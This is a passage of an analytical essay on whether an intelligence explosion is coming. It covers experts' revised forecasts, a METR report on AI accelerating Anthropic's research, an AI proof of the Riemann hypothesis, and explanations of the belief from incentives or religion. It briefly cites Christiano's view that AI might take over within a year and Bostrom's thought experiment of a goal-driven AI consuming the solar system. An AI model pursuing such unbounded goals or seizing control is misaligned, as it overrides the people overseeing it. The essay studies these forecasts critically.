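Fifteen years later Aaronson largely conceded the point. In *On being wrong about AI* (Aaronson, 2023), he recalled telling Yudkowsky in a 2009 podcast that, for all he knew, superhuman AI was thousands of years away. He had thought of this as radical uncertainty, but because he had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, in practice it amounted to a forecast that things would stay much the same.

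The performance of language models around the time of the pandemic changed Aaronson's mind, and he then took a post at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety. He still thought Yudkowsky had been wrong to expect somebody to discover a special key to intelligence, since companies made most of their progress by building larger neural networks. In 2014 Aaronson had thought that a chatbot trained on all the text on the internet ought to be far better than the existing ones, but he assumed that the experts had some good reason for not trying it.

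He asked whether his readers had done any better. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, answered that the theory of 2010 had seemed to rule out such progress by any method in the foreseeable future. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, couldn't decide what to make of Kurzweil. Kurzweil's forecasts seemed to rest on little more than extended curves, but they had been more accurate than Norvig's own. The physicist Mark Srednicki saw no reason to change his mind. He thought even human-level AI was still far off, and proposed testing for it by whether a machine could start from elementary facts alone and find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are.

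By September 2025, Aaronson was using AI in his own speciality, according to a passage reposted by Willison (2025). When the model made mistakes, he explained what was wrong and it tried again, much as a graduate student would. He still didn't think it could write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős had made eighty years earlier about how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson (2026) acknowledged that luck may have played a part, since outsiders hear less about the problems on which a model fails, and human mathematicians had mostly been trying to prove this conjecture true. But he asked people who still expected AI progress to stall what limit they thought it would reach, and why.

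In November he went further. He wrote that the past week was "very much like I would've always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity", in a post quoted by Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026). He meant a flood of results in mathematics and computer science, and he hoped it would stay within those fields. He also said that reliable sources had told him of undisclosed breakthroughs in cryptography, though he hadn't seen the details. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

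Aaronson's history is useful because he listed his reasons in advance, so anyone can check which ones failed. He was largely right that nobody could estimate the distance, since hardly anyone did so correctly, but he was wrong to conclude that it was long.

### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Several older researchers changed their minds in the same way, but more abruptly, in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google that spring so he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. On Twitter, he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

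Hinton changed his mind partly because of a comparison with the brain. He told MIT Technology Review that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. That suggested to him that the models might have a better learning method than people do. A thousand copies of a model can also each train on different material and share the results directly, without having to teach one another in words as people do.

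Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for this work, told the US Senate in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only a few years or a couple of decades. The third winner, Yann LeCun, had the same expertise and had seen the same models, but he disagreed with both. He thought language models lacked an understanding of the physical world and that making them larger would not supply it.

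Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, has changed his mind the most. For decades he accepted that machines might in principle rival people, but thought the prospect too remote to worry about. In June 2022 he reported in The Economist that GPT-3 would answer absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, and called its answers "cluelessly clueless". A year later he said in a podcast interview that he expected AI to overtake humanity soon, and that seeing his core beliefs collapse was a "very traumatic experience".

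All three men changed their minds because of what the models could do, which is relevant mainly to Chalmers's first two premises, that machines will equal and then surpass people. GPT-4's answers gave them little evidence about whether such machines would then improve themselves at a growing rate. Finding that evidence required looking inside a company that was trying to make this happen.

### The METR report

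METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The company gave it data on computing power and training, shared results from unreleased models, and let it interview staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by an index of test scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

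METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The extra speed was 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's share was about 0.7, making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

In informal polls described in the same report, employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these guesses very little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same amount. If AI did a little under half of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about 59 per cent as long, a speed-up of 1.7 times. The polls and the test scores can therefore both be roughly right, but only if a large part of the research still runs at its old pace.

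People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, and it found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It wasn't confident about this, because it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the study. It also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

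Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, in a statement printed by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, and said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public still can't see most of the argument for the conclusion.

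Even the acceleration is hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that data on Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the idea that progress jumped once, in the spring, and then continued at its former rate. He notes that someone who looked only at the released models could still argue this.

### New dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", revised its forecasts five days after METR reported. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. By their rough definition, such an AI exists once a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team but no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all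 white-collar work will exist before 2028.

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |
| Sentinel, a forecasting group | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |

Sentinel's dates appear in Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article that takes its title from an expert's admission.

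These forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, and Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported the delay alongside Gary Marcus's verdict that the scenario was "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates for the automation of programming forward by more than a year, because coding models had improved faster than the forecasters expected. By August, the dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had barely changed.

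A forecast that changes this often is sensitive to evidence, which is good, but the latest version is not settled. Lifland and colleagues published the November update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Their most important input was METR's estimate, which put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. However, METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up factor anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

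Paul Christiano's warning attracted at least as much notice, because he had long been the moderate in this debate. He helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, and argued for years against Yudkowsky that AI would transform the world gradually enough for people to see it coming. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel there was a 15 per cent chance that by 2030 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of the sun's energy, and a 40 per cent chance by 2040.

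In November 2026 Christiano gave three days of talks and another interview to Patel. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI might take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until safety research and security are in much better condition. His two forecasts can't be compared numerically because "might" is not a probability, but they plainly reflect different views of the next few years.

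Mowshowitz is alarmed, but he thinks some people overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under one half, and worries that others now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also asks why the report surprised anyone, since Anthropic had already published speed-ups of at least 1.5 for one recent model and 1.7 for another. Yet Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, had expected no more than 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Many of the November revisions therefore seem to have come from forecasters who had discounted Anthropic's figures and trusted them more once an outside organisation reported a similar one.

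### The Riemann hypothesis

Anyone can check the other major evidence of that month. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers at a known average rate. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that their actual distribution always stays close to that average. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

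The Riemann hypothesis had a special place in arguments about AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls that Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI whose only goal was to settle the hypothesis and which turned the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Bostrom was illustrating the danger of a goal without limits, not predicting how much intelligence a proof would take, and the actual proof caused no such disaster.

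Yudkowsky used the problem more as a test. In December 2024 he told his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way immediately, because the news would come eventually. When it came, he called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Such uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same process can produce weapons-grade uranium.

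Believers and doubters had both chosen this problem in advance. That made it harder for sceptics to say, as they could after each earlier success, that AI had solved a problem that happened to suit it. Forecasters had not expected a solution so soon. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was about 2035, and in July it had been the 2040s. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve any further Millennium problem by the end of the year. Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 35 days before the announcement.

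Still, people have chosen bad tests before. In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do nothing else. Claude is far more versatile than Deep Blue, but a task can seem to require a general mind simply because only general minds have done it so far.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis stunned mathematicians before they understood it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that he had never expected to see even the weaker version that OpenAI proved in October. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" and thought, at first glance, that it used completely different ingredients. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said mathematicians knew it was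 correct but didn't know what it was. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) compared it to Move 37, the move with which a computer astonished human experts in a 2016 Go match.

Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because a proof seemed to require a new type of mathematics, or a new link between distant parts of it. If Claude's proof contains such ideas, it's evidence of real invention, but if it combines an enormous quantity of known techniques in a new way, the problem was more approachable than people thought. James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, said it was too early to tell. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has spent almost twelve years on a proof without AI, which is still incomplete. His former supervisor finds it credible, though Masullo says it is not fit to submit. If his proof succeeds,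 it will support the second explanation.

Alpöge's part in the work also matters, because recursive self-improvement means progress with little or no human help. He says he guided Claude to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

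### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that making better AI is one of those things. Others expect ability in mathematics to come with ability elsewhere. After AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers said in Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* that a model capable of this was probably capable of "lots of other things". According to Omni's *AI-chefen*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was close.

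Understanding AI gives equal space to the opposing possibility, that the intelligence that proves theorems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. We may end up with machines that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* ranks the sciences by how far they depend on pure deduction. Mathematics and theoretical computer science come first, and AI has quickly come to excel at both. Physicists need evidence from nature to determine which of several consistent theories is true, and an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, without getting a realistic theory of quantum gravity.

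AI research lies between the two. Its results are far easier to check than a wedding plan, but experiments are expensive, and a good score may not mean that the model is good at anything useful. Lean can check a proof cheaply and with almost no risk of error, so the Riemann proof strongly supports the claim that AI can surpass people wherever checking is cheap and exact. It is weaker evidence about what happens when each check is slow, expensive and a little misleading. METR's estimate of 1.7 is a better guide to those cases.

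### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed case against expecting a singularity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool under human control and that its effects will take decades to spread. A normal technology can still be important. Electricity and the internet are normal in this sense, and both changed how nearly everyone lives.

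They distinguish four things that people often call "AI progress": researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people begin to use the products, and finally whole organisations change how they work. Only the first can happen as fast as laboratory research. The classic example of slow adoption is electricity in factories. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little for manufacturing productivity for about forty years. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed almost nothing else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings and workers with new skills.

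Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold American hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but outside researchers who checked it in a hospital found that it missed two thirds of the cases. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and even a more capable model would still need to be tested on real patients.

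They also question how much power greater intelligence would bring. People today can do far more than people ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and institutions. They consider AI another of those tools, so they think the proper comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. On some tasks, there may be little room to improve on human performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, especially teams of them, at predicting world events, because so much depends on chance. Like Pinker, they regard "superintelligence" as too vague to base forecasts on.

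This case is weakest for AI research itself. Unlike a hospital, which has regulators and patients to consider, an AI company can adopt its newest model the day it finishes training, without having to persuade customers or directly put lives at stake. If an intelligence explosion is possible, it would start in the one industry where the obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest. METR's study partly supports both sides. Anthropic adopted its models quickly, and its research accelerated. But employees who felt twelve times as productive worked for a company that had become about twice as fast, which is the kind of gap that *AI as Normal Technology* would lead one to expect.

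In a recent essay, Richard Hanania accepts the believers' prediction about how fast AI would improve, but not their prediction that such AI would transform the world. Someone in 2020 who knew what the models of 2026 could do would probably have expected mass unemployment or an economic boom by now, but neither has happened. The believers need to explain why, and judging by how similar predictions have turned out, "it will happen next year" is the least credible answer.

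One explanation is that AI revenue is still small relative to the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $100 billion a year by July 2026, less than a thousandth of the world's output. That revenue could double three times and still be less than 1 per cent of output. In Kurzweil's example, lily pads also cover less than 1 per cent of a lake seven doublings before they cover all of it. But every product that grows fast for a few years and then levels off also starts with a small share, so the small share is compatible with either view.

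A second explanation is that most companies are still adding AI without reorganizing their work around it, much as early factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same layout. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present, but it leaves open whether AI will eventually do the reorganizing itself.

Hanania's is a fair test of the claim that AI will transform the economy, but it is slow. Governments publish growth figures months late, and an intelligence explosion would show up in them only after its products had spread beyond the companies that made them. Lifland and Christiano want governments or companies to slow development before then, based on evidence that Anthropic has mostly withheld. Someone who waits for the economic statistics avoids being misled by a company's private data, but risks learning the answer too late to act on it.

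## Do incentives, workplace culture or religious hope explain the belief?

Many of the people who see AI research most closely work for companies that gain when investors believe in an intelligence explosion. They may expect one because of what they see at work, or because of who pays them. Some doubters instead blame the influence of like-minded colleagues, or think the singularity is an old religious hope in technical language. These explanations could all be partly right, and each makes testable predictions.

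### Companies and universities

Severin Field, who surveyed 111 experts to find out why they disagree, also helped to interview 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. Seven of the 25 had written papers that came up in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight had taken part in workshops on related subjects at two leading AI conferences. The other ten came through personal contacts, including contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also paid for the study. The interviewers asked early participants to suggest people who might hold different views from their own.

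Seven participants were research scientists at frontier AI companies, and four more had left such companies. Nine came from universities (three professors, a postdoctoral researcher and five doctoral students), three from other companies and two from non-profit organisations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the participants spoke anonymously.

Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But accepting that something is possible doesn't mean expecting it, and sixteen of the interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about the supply of computing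 power.

Company and university researchers disagreed about what lies in between. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements. The academics' views varied more, and several thought that AI would first need fundamentally new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce research that changes a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such research in advance. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company scientist objected to the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement because he thought self-improvement was already happening and would continue gradually.

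Company staff said their confidence came from experience. A former employee said people there remember what the systems could do two and four years earlier, and also remember the arguments for why progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". All seven current employees reported regular discussions of self-improvement at work, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised it themselves.

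The academics described a more skeptical atmosphere. They have watched AI researchers break promises for decades, and peer review rewards people for finding faults. "If you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough," one professor said. A doctoral student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion among academics risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

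So each side can attribute its own view to evidence and the other side's to social pressure. METR's study of Anthropic is a partial check on the company side. The acceleration it found began the month after the interviews ended, so people who saw a clear path ahead were not merely repeating what colleagues said. But the employees' guesses about their own productivity were much higher, which shows that personal experience can be a poor guide to the pace of a whole organisation.

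Both sides also get little practice at forecasting an intelligence explosion. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, summarise research on when experts judge well, and the most important condition is quick feedback. A company researcher who guesses what the next model will do learns the answer in months, but nobody has ever learned whether a guess about an intelligence explosion was right.

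### People who choose their colleagues

Some of the company staff explained the divide more simply, saying that "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. Suppose 20 of 100 university researchers expect an explosion, and 10 of those 20 join a company. Everyone who moved expects an explosion, compared with 10 of the 90 who stayed, although nobody has changed their mind.

Older data suggest that this sorting began before the present boom. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) published a recount of an edited version of the collection, grouped by the predictors' type of work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with the full range of human abilities.

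| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong, who did the recount, called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. But people who had chosen to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, at a time when hardly anyone was getting rich from it. They presumably chose the work partly because they thought it could succeed. That makes their agreement with one another much weaker evidence, though they could still be right.

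Where people live may also affect whether they take the idea seriously. A professor from China told the interviewers that when he writes about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people don't think it is possible. He described Chinese AI companies as practical businesses that "just want to use AI to make some money". Participants with experience of Germany and Britain also found people there more sceptical than in Silicon Valley. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative, since they rely on a few people's impressions of those around them.

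The rest of the study needs similar caution. Its participants are not a random sample, and people who have published on self-improving AI are more likely than most to consider it important, so the 20 out of 25 who called it an urgent risk can't represent AI researchers as a whole. Field sorted the answers into themes without a second reader to check his work. The team had Claude, a product of one of the companies in the study, judge each participant's opinions for the charts. The counts also seem to depend on the method. In the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expect companies to increasingly keep their best research models to themselves, but in its chart, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expect this.

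The groups are also very small. If only two thirds of company researchers regularly discussed self-improvement at work, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that all seven people in a random sample would report doing so. The interviews are better evidence of what reasons people give than of how common those reasons are.

### Do the companies' interests explain it?

A startup founder among the participants said that the leading companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and that doing so means managing investors' expectations. The more sceptical participants concluded that companies have more to gain by exaggerating than universities do, because companies answer to investors and universities to reviewers.

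Financial incentives could lead employees to say things they don't believe, or to believe them because it is convenient. The interviews count against the first explanation, because employees still took an intelligence explosion seriously when they spoke anonymously and couldn't raise the company's share price. The second explanation is much harder to rule out. People rarely notice when they believe something because it benefits them financially, so an interviewer can't find out by asking them.

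Commercial interest can't explain where the idea came from. Good described his chain of self-improving machines in 1962 and Vinge gave his talk in 1993, and neither had an AI company to promote. But commercial interest may well explain why the idea has since spread so far and why chief executives repeat it so often.

The Chinese professor's account also fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, because Chinese companies want money too. If he is right about them, the relevant incentive depends on how a company gets its money. A company that depends on sales needs a product that works this year, whereas one that depends on investment benefits from the promise of an enormous future market. This more careful version fits his account, but one professor's account is weak evidence.

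Some people also act against their financial interest. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and other employees of AI companies have resigned or called publicly for a slowdown. Those who resign give up a very large salary and often shares. An incentive to exaggerate the value of AI would explain confident promises from staff, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would describe their employer's main product as a danger to everyone alive and ask governments to restrain it.

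Defenders of the theory answer that a warning can advertise a product, because anything that could end the world must be powerful, and that strict rules might keep smaller competitors out of the market. This suspicion is reasonable about a chief executive who gives warnings and keeps building, but much less convincing about an employee who leaves or who wants their own company to stop training new models. The theory also risks becoming untestable, because if both promises and warnings show that employees are selling something, nothing they could say would count against it.

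Resigning doesn't rule out incentives, though. People who leave may keep the shares they already own, and some gain public attention or a post at a safety organisation. Most employees stay, as the incentive theory predicts. Even a real sacrifice shows only that a person is sincere, and people have given up far more than a salary for false beliefs.

A better test would compare people's opinions before and after they leave their jobs. The closest evidence in the interviews comes from four former employees, whose views on the path to automated research were mixed, unlike those of current staff. The belief may fade once people are no longer paid, or doubters may have been more likely to leave in the first place, and four people are too few to tell which.

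### The religious reading

Scholars of religion offer a different explanation, based on what believers hope for. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compares popular books about the singularity with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. He focuses mainly on Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote about copying human minds into machines as early as 1978.

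Geraci and Robinson (2019) define "Apocalyptic AI" in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. Its believers divide the world into mind and body, and value the mind. They feel alienated from their bodies, which learn slowly and then die. They expect a glorious new world of computation to replace the present one, and hope to enter it by uploading their minds into machines. In the ancient version, God defeats evil, establishes a new kingdom and gives the faithful angelic bodies so they can live there forever. Both versions include the resurrection of the dead, which Moravec proposed to achieve by simulating them.

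Geraci points out that Kurzweil openly calls his work a "spiritual quest", and he doesn't accuse anyone of hiding a religion. He says the religious influence matters whether or not the predictions come true. His evidence that religion is an influence, and not just a resemblance, comes partly from Japan. In Shinto, the country's traditional religion, sacred power can be present in natural and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests sometimes performed ceremonies when factories introduced early industrial robots. Japanese writers on robotics tended to imagine robots as companions and wrote less about machines replacing the human body.

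The two countries in this comparison differ in many ways besides religion. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia also expect HLMI sooner than others do, which is some evidence against the view that the belief comes mainly from Judaism and Christianity. This doesn't refute Geraci, because HLMI isn't the same as a singularity and the Chinese professor reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion. But it suggests that people don't need a background in Western apocalyptic writing to expect powerful machines soon.

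In 2010 a contributor to LessWrong, a community that considers itself strictly secular, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. The suggestion, later called Roko's basilisk, made some readers seriously anxious. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* compares it to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is safer because a mistaken believer loses little, while a mistaken unbeliever may go to hell. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Beth Singler (2017), an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, treats the episode as "implicit religion", a religious pattern among people who explicitly reject religion.

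She seems right about the pattern. But the episode concerned one frightening idea on one forum, and Good's argument does not depend on that idea.

A few people have explicitly made AI a religion. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church devoted to it. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed the church in 2021, gave its remaining $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund, and announced in November 2023 that he was restarting it.

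It is less clear how much any of this affects people who build AI. When Geraci visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. His survey of robot enthusiasts found that 30 per cent had read at least one book of the kind he studies. That is a large readership, but he notes that day-to-day robotics research doesn't depend on those books.

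### Where the comparison fits

The resemblance to religion depends greatly on whose singularity one compares.

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Kurzweil and Moravec | Good and Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transformation of human life | Yes, soon | Yes, within decades | Yes, but Chalmers allows centuries |
| Humanity saved or lost | Both, depending on the person | Mostly saved | Either is possible |
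| Victory over death | Yes | Yes | Not part of the argument |
| A certain outcome | Yes, because God has decided it | Yes, because evolution leads to it | No, people could prevent it |
| A cause that people can measure | No | In part | Yes, the returns to AI research |

Kurzweil's version fits the religious pattern closely, while the argument that persuades most researchers fits it only at the top of the table. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford, 2021) uses a broader category, which includes any belief that technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race, so it covers people who fear AI as well as those who long for it. But the category is so broad that a belief can fit it and still have an ordinary cause. Fear of nuclear war fits it, and people don't generally dismiss that fear as religious, because the bombs exist.

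In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) call AI a millenarian project because its final goal, a machine equal to a human being, always seems to lie in the future. Religious groups have often set a new date when the old one passed, so to tell forecasting from prophecy we have to look at when and why people change their dates, not just whether they do. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier in response to new evidence about the pace of progress, and it did so before the original dates had passed. The goal has also come nearer in researchers' estimates, since the typical researcher's expected wait for HLMI more than halved between 2016 and 2024.

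Kurzweil does less well by this standard. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* finds that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His promises about ageing have been more definite and are easier to check. He once expected to be biologically forty again by 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him saying that year that medicine would reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2029, after which a diligent person would gain at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passed.

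Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 22 discussed what would change their minds, or at least what signs they would look for. One researcher at a large technology company wanted to see AI get better at judging research ideas in fields it had not trained on. The Chinese professor wanted a model that could write 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct. That has now happened in at least one programming language, since Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long and passed a computer's check.

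### Is it faith?

A more formal version of the charge concerns believers' reasons and ignores their hopes. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Bringsjord and Bringsjord allow three possible bases for believing in something very important that nobody has yet seen. A rationalist wants a proof, or at least a very strong deductive argument. An empiricist wants to perceive the thing directly. A fideist believes without evidence, or even against it. They find no proof that the singularity will come within a century or so, and nobody has seen it, so they conclude that believers are fideists. They add that fideists may have a place in religion but not in science.

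In reply to a later version of the argument, Vinge agreed that pure rationalism was useless for discussing the singularity, but added that it wasn't much use for anything outside mathematics. Scientists combine reasoning with observation and experiment, but this is rarely possible for questions about future technology, so he thought people should imagine several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is happening. He was also more relaxed about faith than his critics, writing that without some of it among entrepreneurs there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

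Vinge's main point is right and can be put more strongly. The three categories leave out the way people form most of their reasonable beliefs about the future. An engineer who expects a bridge to last eighty years has no proof and has not seen the eightieth year, but has evidence that makes the belief probable. By the Bringsjords' standard, this belief would be faith, and so would any forecast of the climate in 2100.

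Their own argument also uses some ordinary evidence. They wrote that "a sharp toddler of today makes a mockery of" any machine that attempts natural language, and they counted this against the singularity. The observation was fair in 2011 but is no longer true. If machines' failure to use language was evidence against the belief, their success must be some evidence for it. Evidence can therefore count for or against the belief, whether or not the people who hold it respond to that evidence.

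Vinge planned for being wrong, which believers in a prophecy seldom do. His talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) was about the long future that people would face if the singularity never came.

### Just in time to live for ever

One version of the religious explanation can be tested numerically. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several of her colleagues expected to escape death by uploading their minds into computers. She collected public predictions of when this would become possible and compared each date with the year the person who made it would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who described her 1993 talk, the years matched in every case.

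Maes did not keep the data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, gathered predictions of the singularity to see whether they followed the same pattern. He named the resulting "law" after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. His own figures barely support it, since only about half the predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime, even assuming that everyone would live to 100.

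Expecting to live to see the singularity isn't suspicious, because anyone under sixty who has good reasons to think it is twenty years away will expect to live that long. Maes's original observation, that the predicted dates fell shortly before each person's expected death, was more damaging because that pattern would appear if people chose the dates out of hope.

Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they concluded that the law fails. The conclusion is probably right, but the figure is weak evidence by itself, because some predictions would fall in that range by chance. A 57-year-old man who predicts AI in about 25 years is placing it near the end of his expected life, even if he has never thought about immortality.

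AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* uses a better test on a later version of the same data. If everyone expected AI to arrive at the end of their life, at about eighty, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a sixty-year-old a wait of twenty, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which means that older people expected to wait about as long as younger people.

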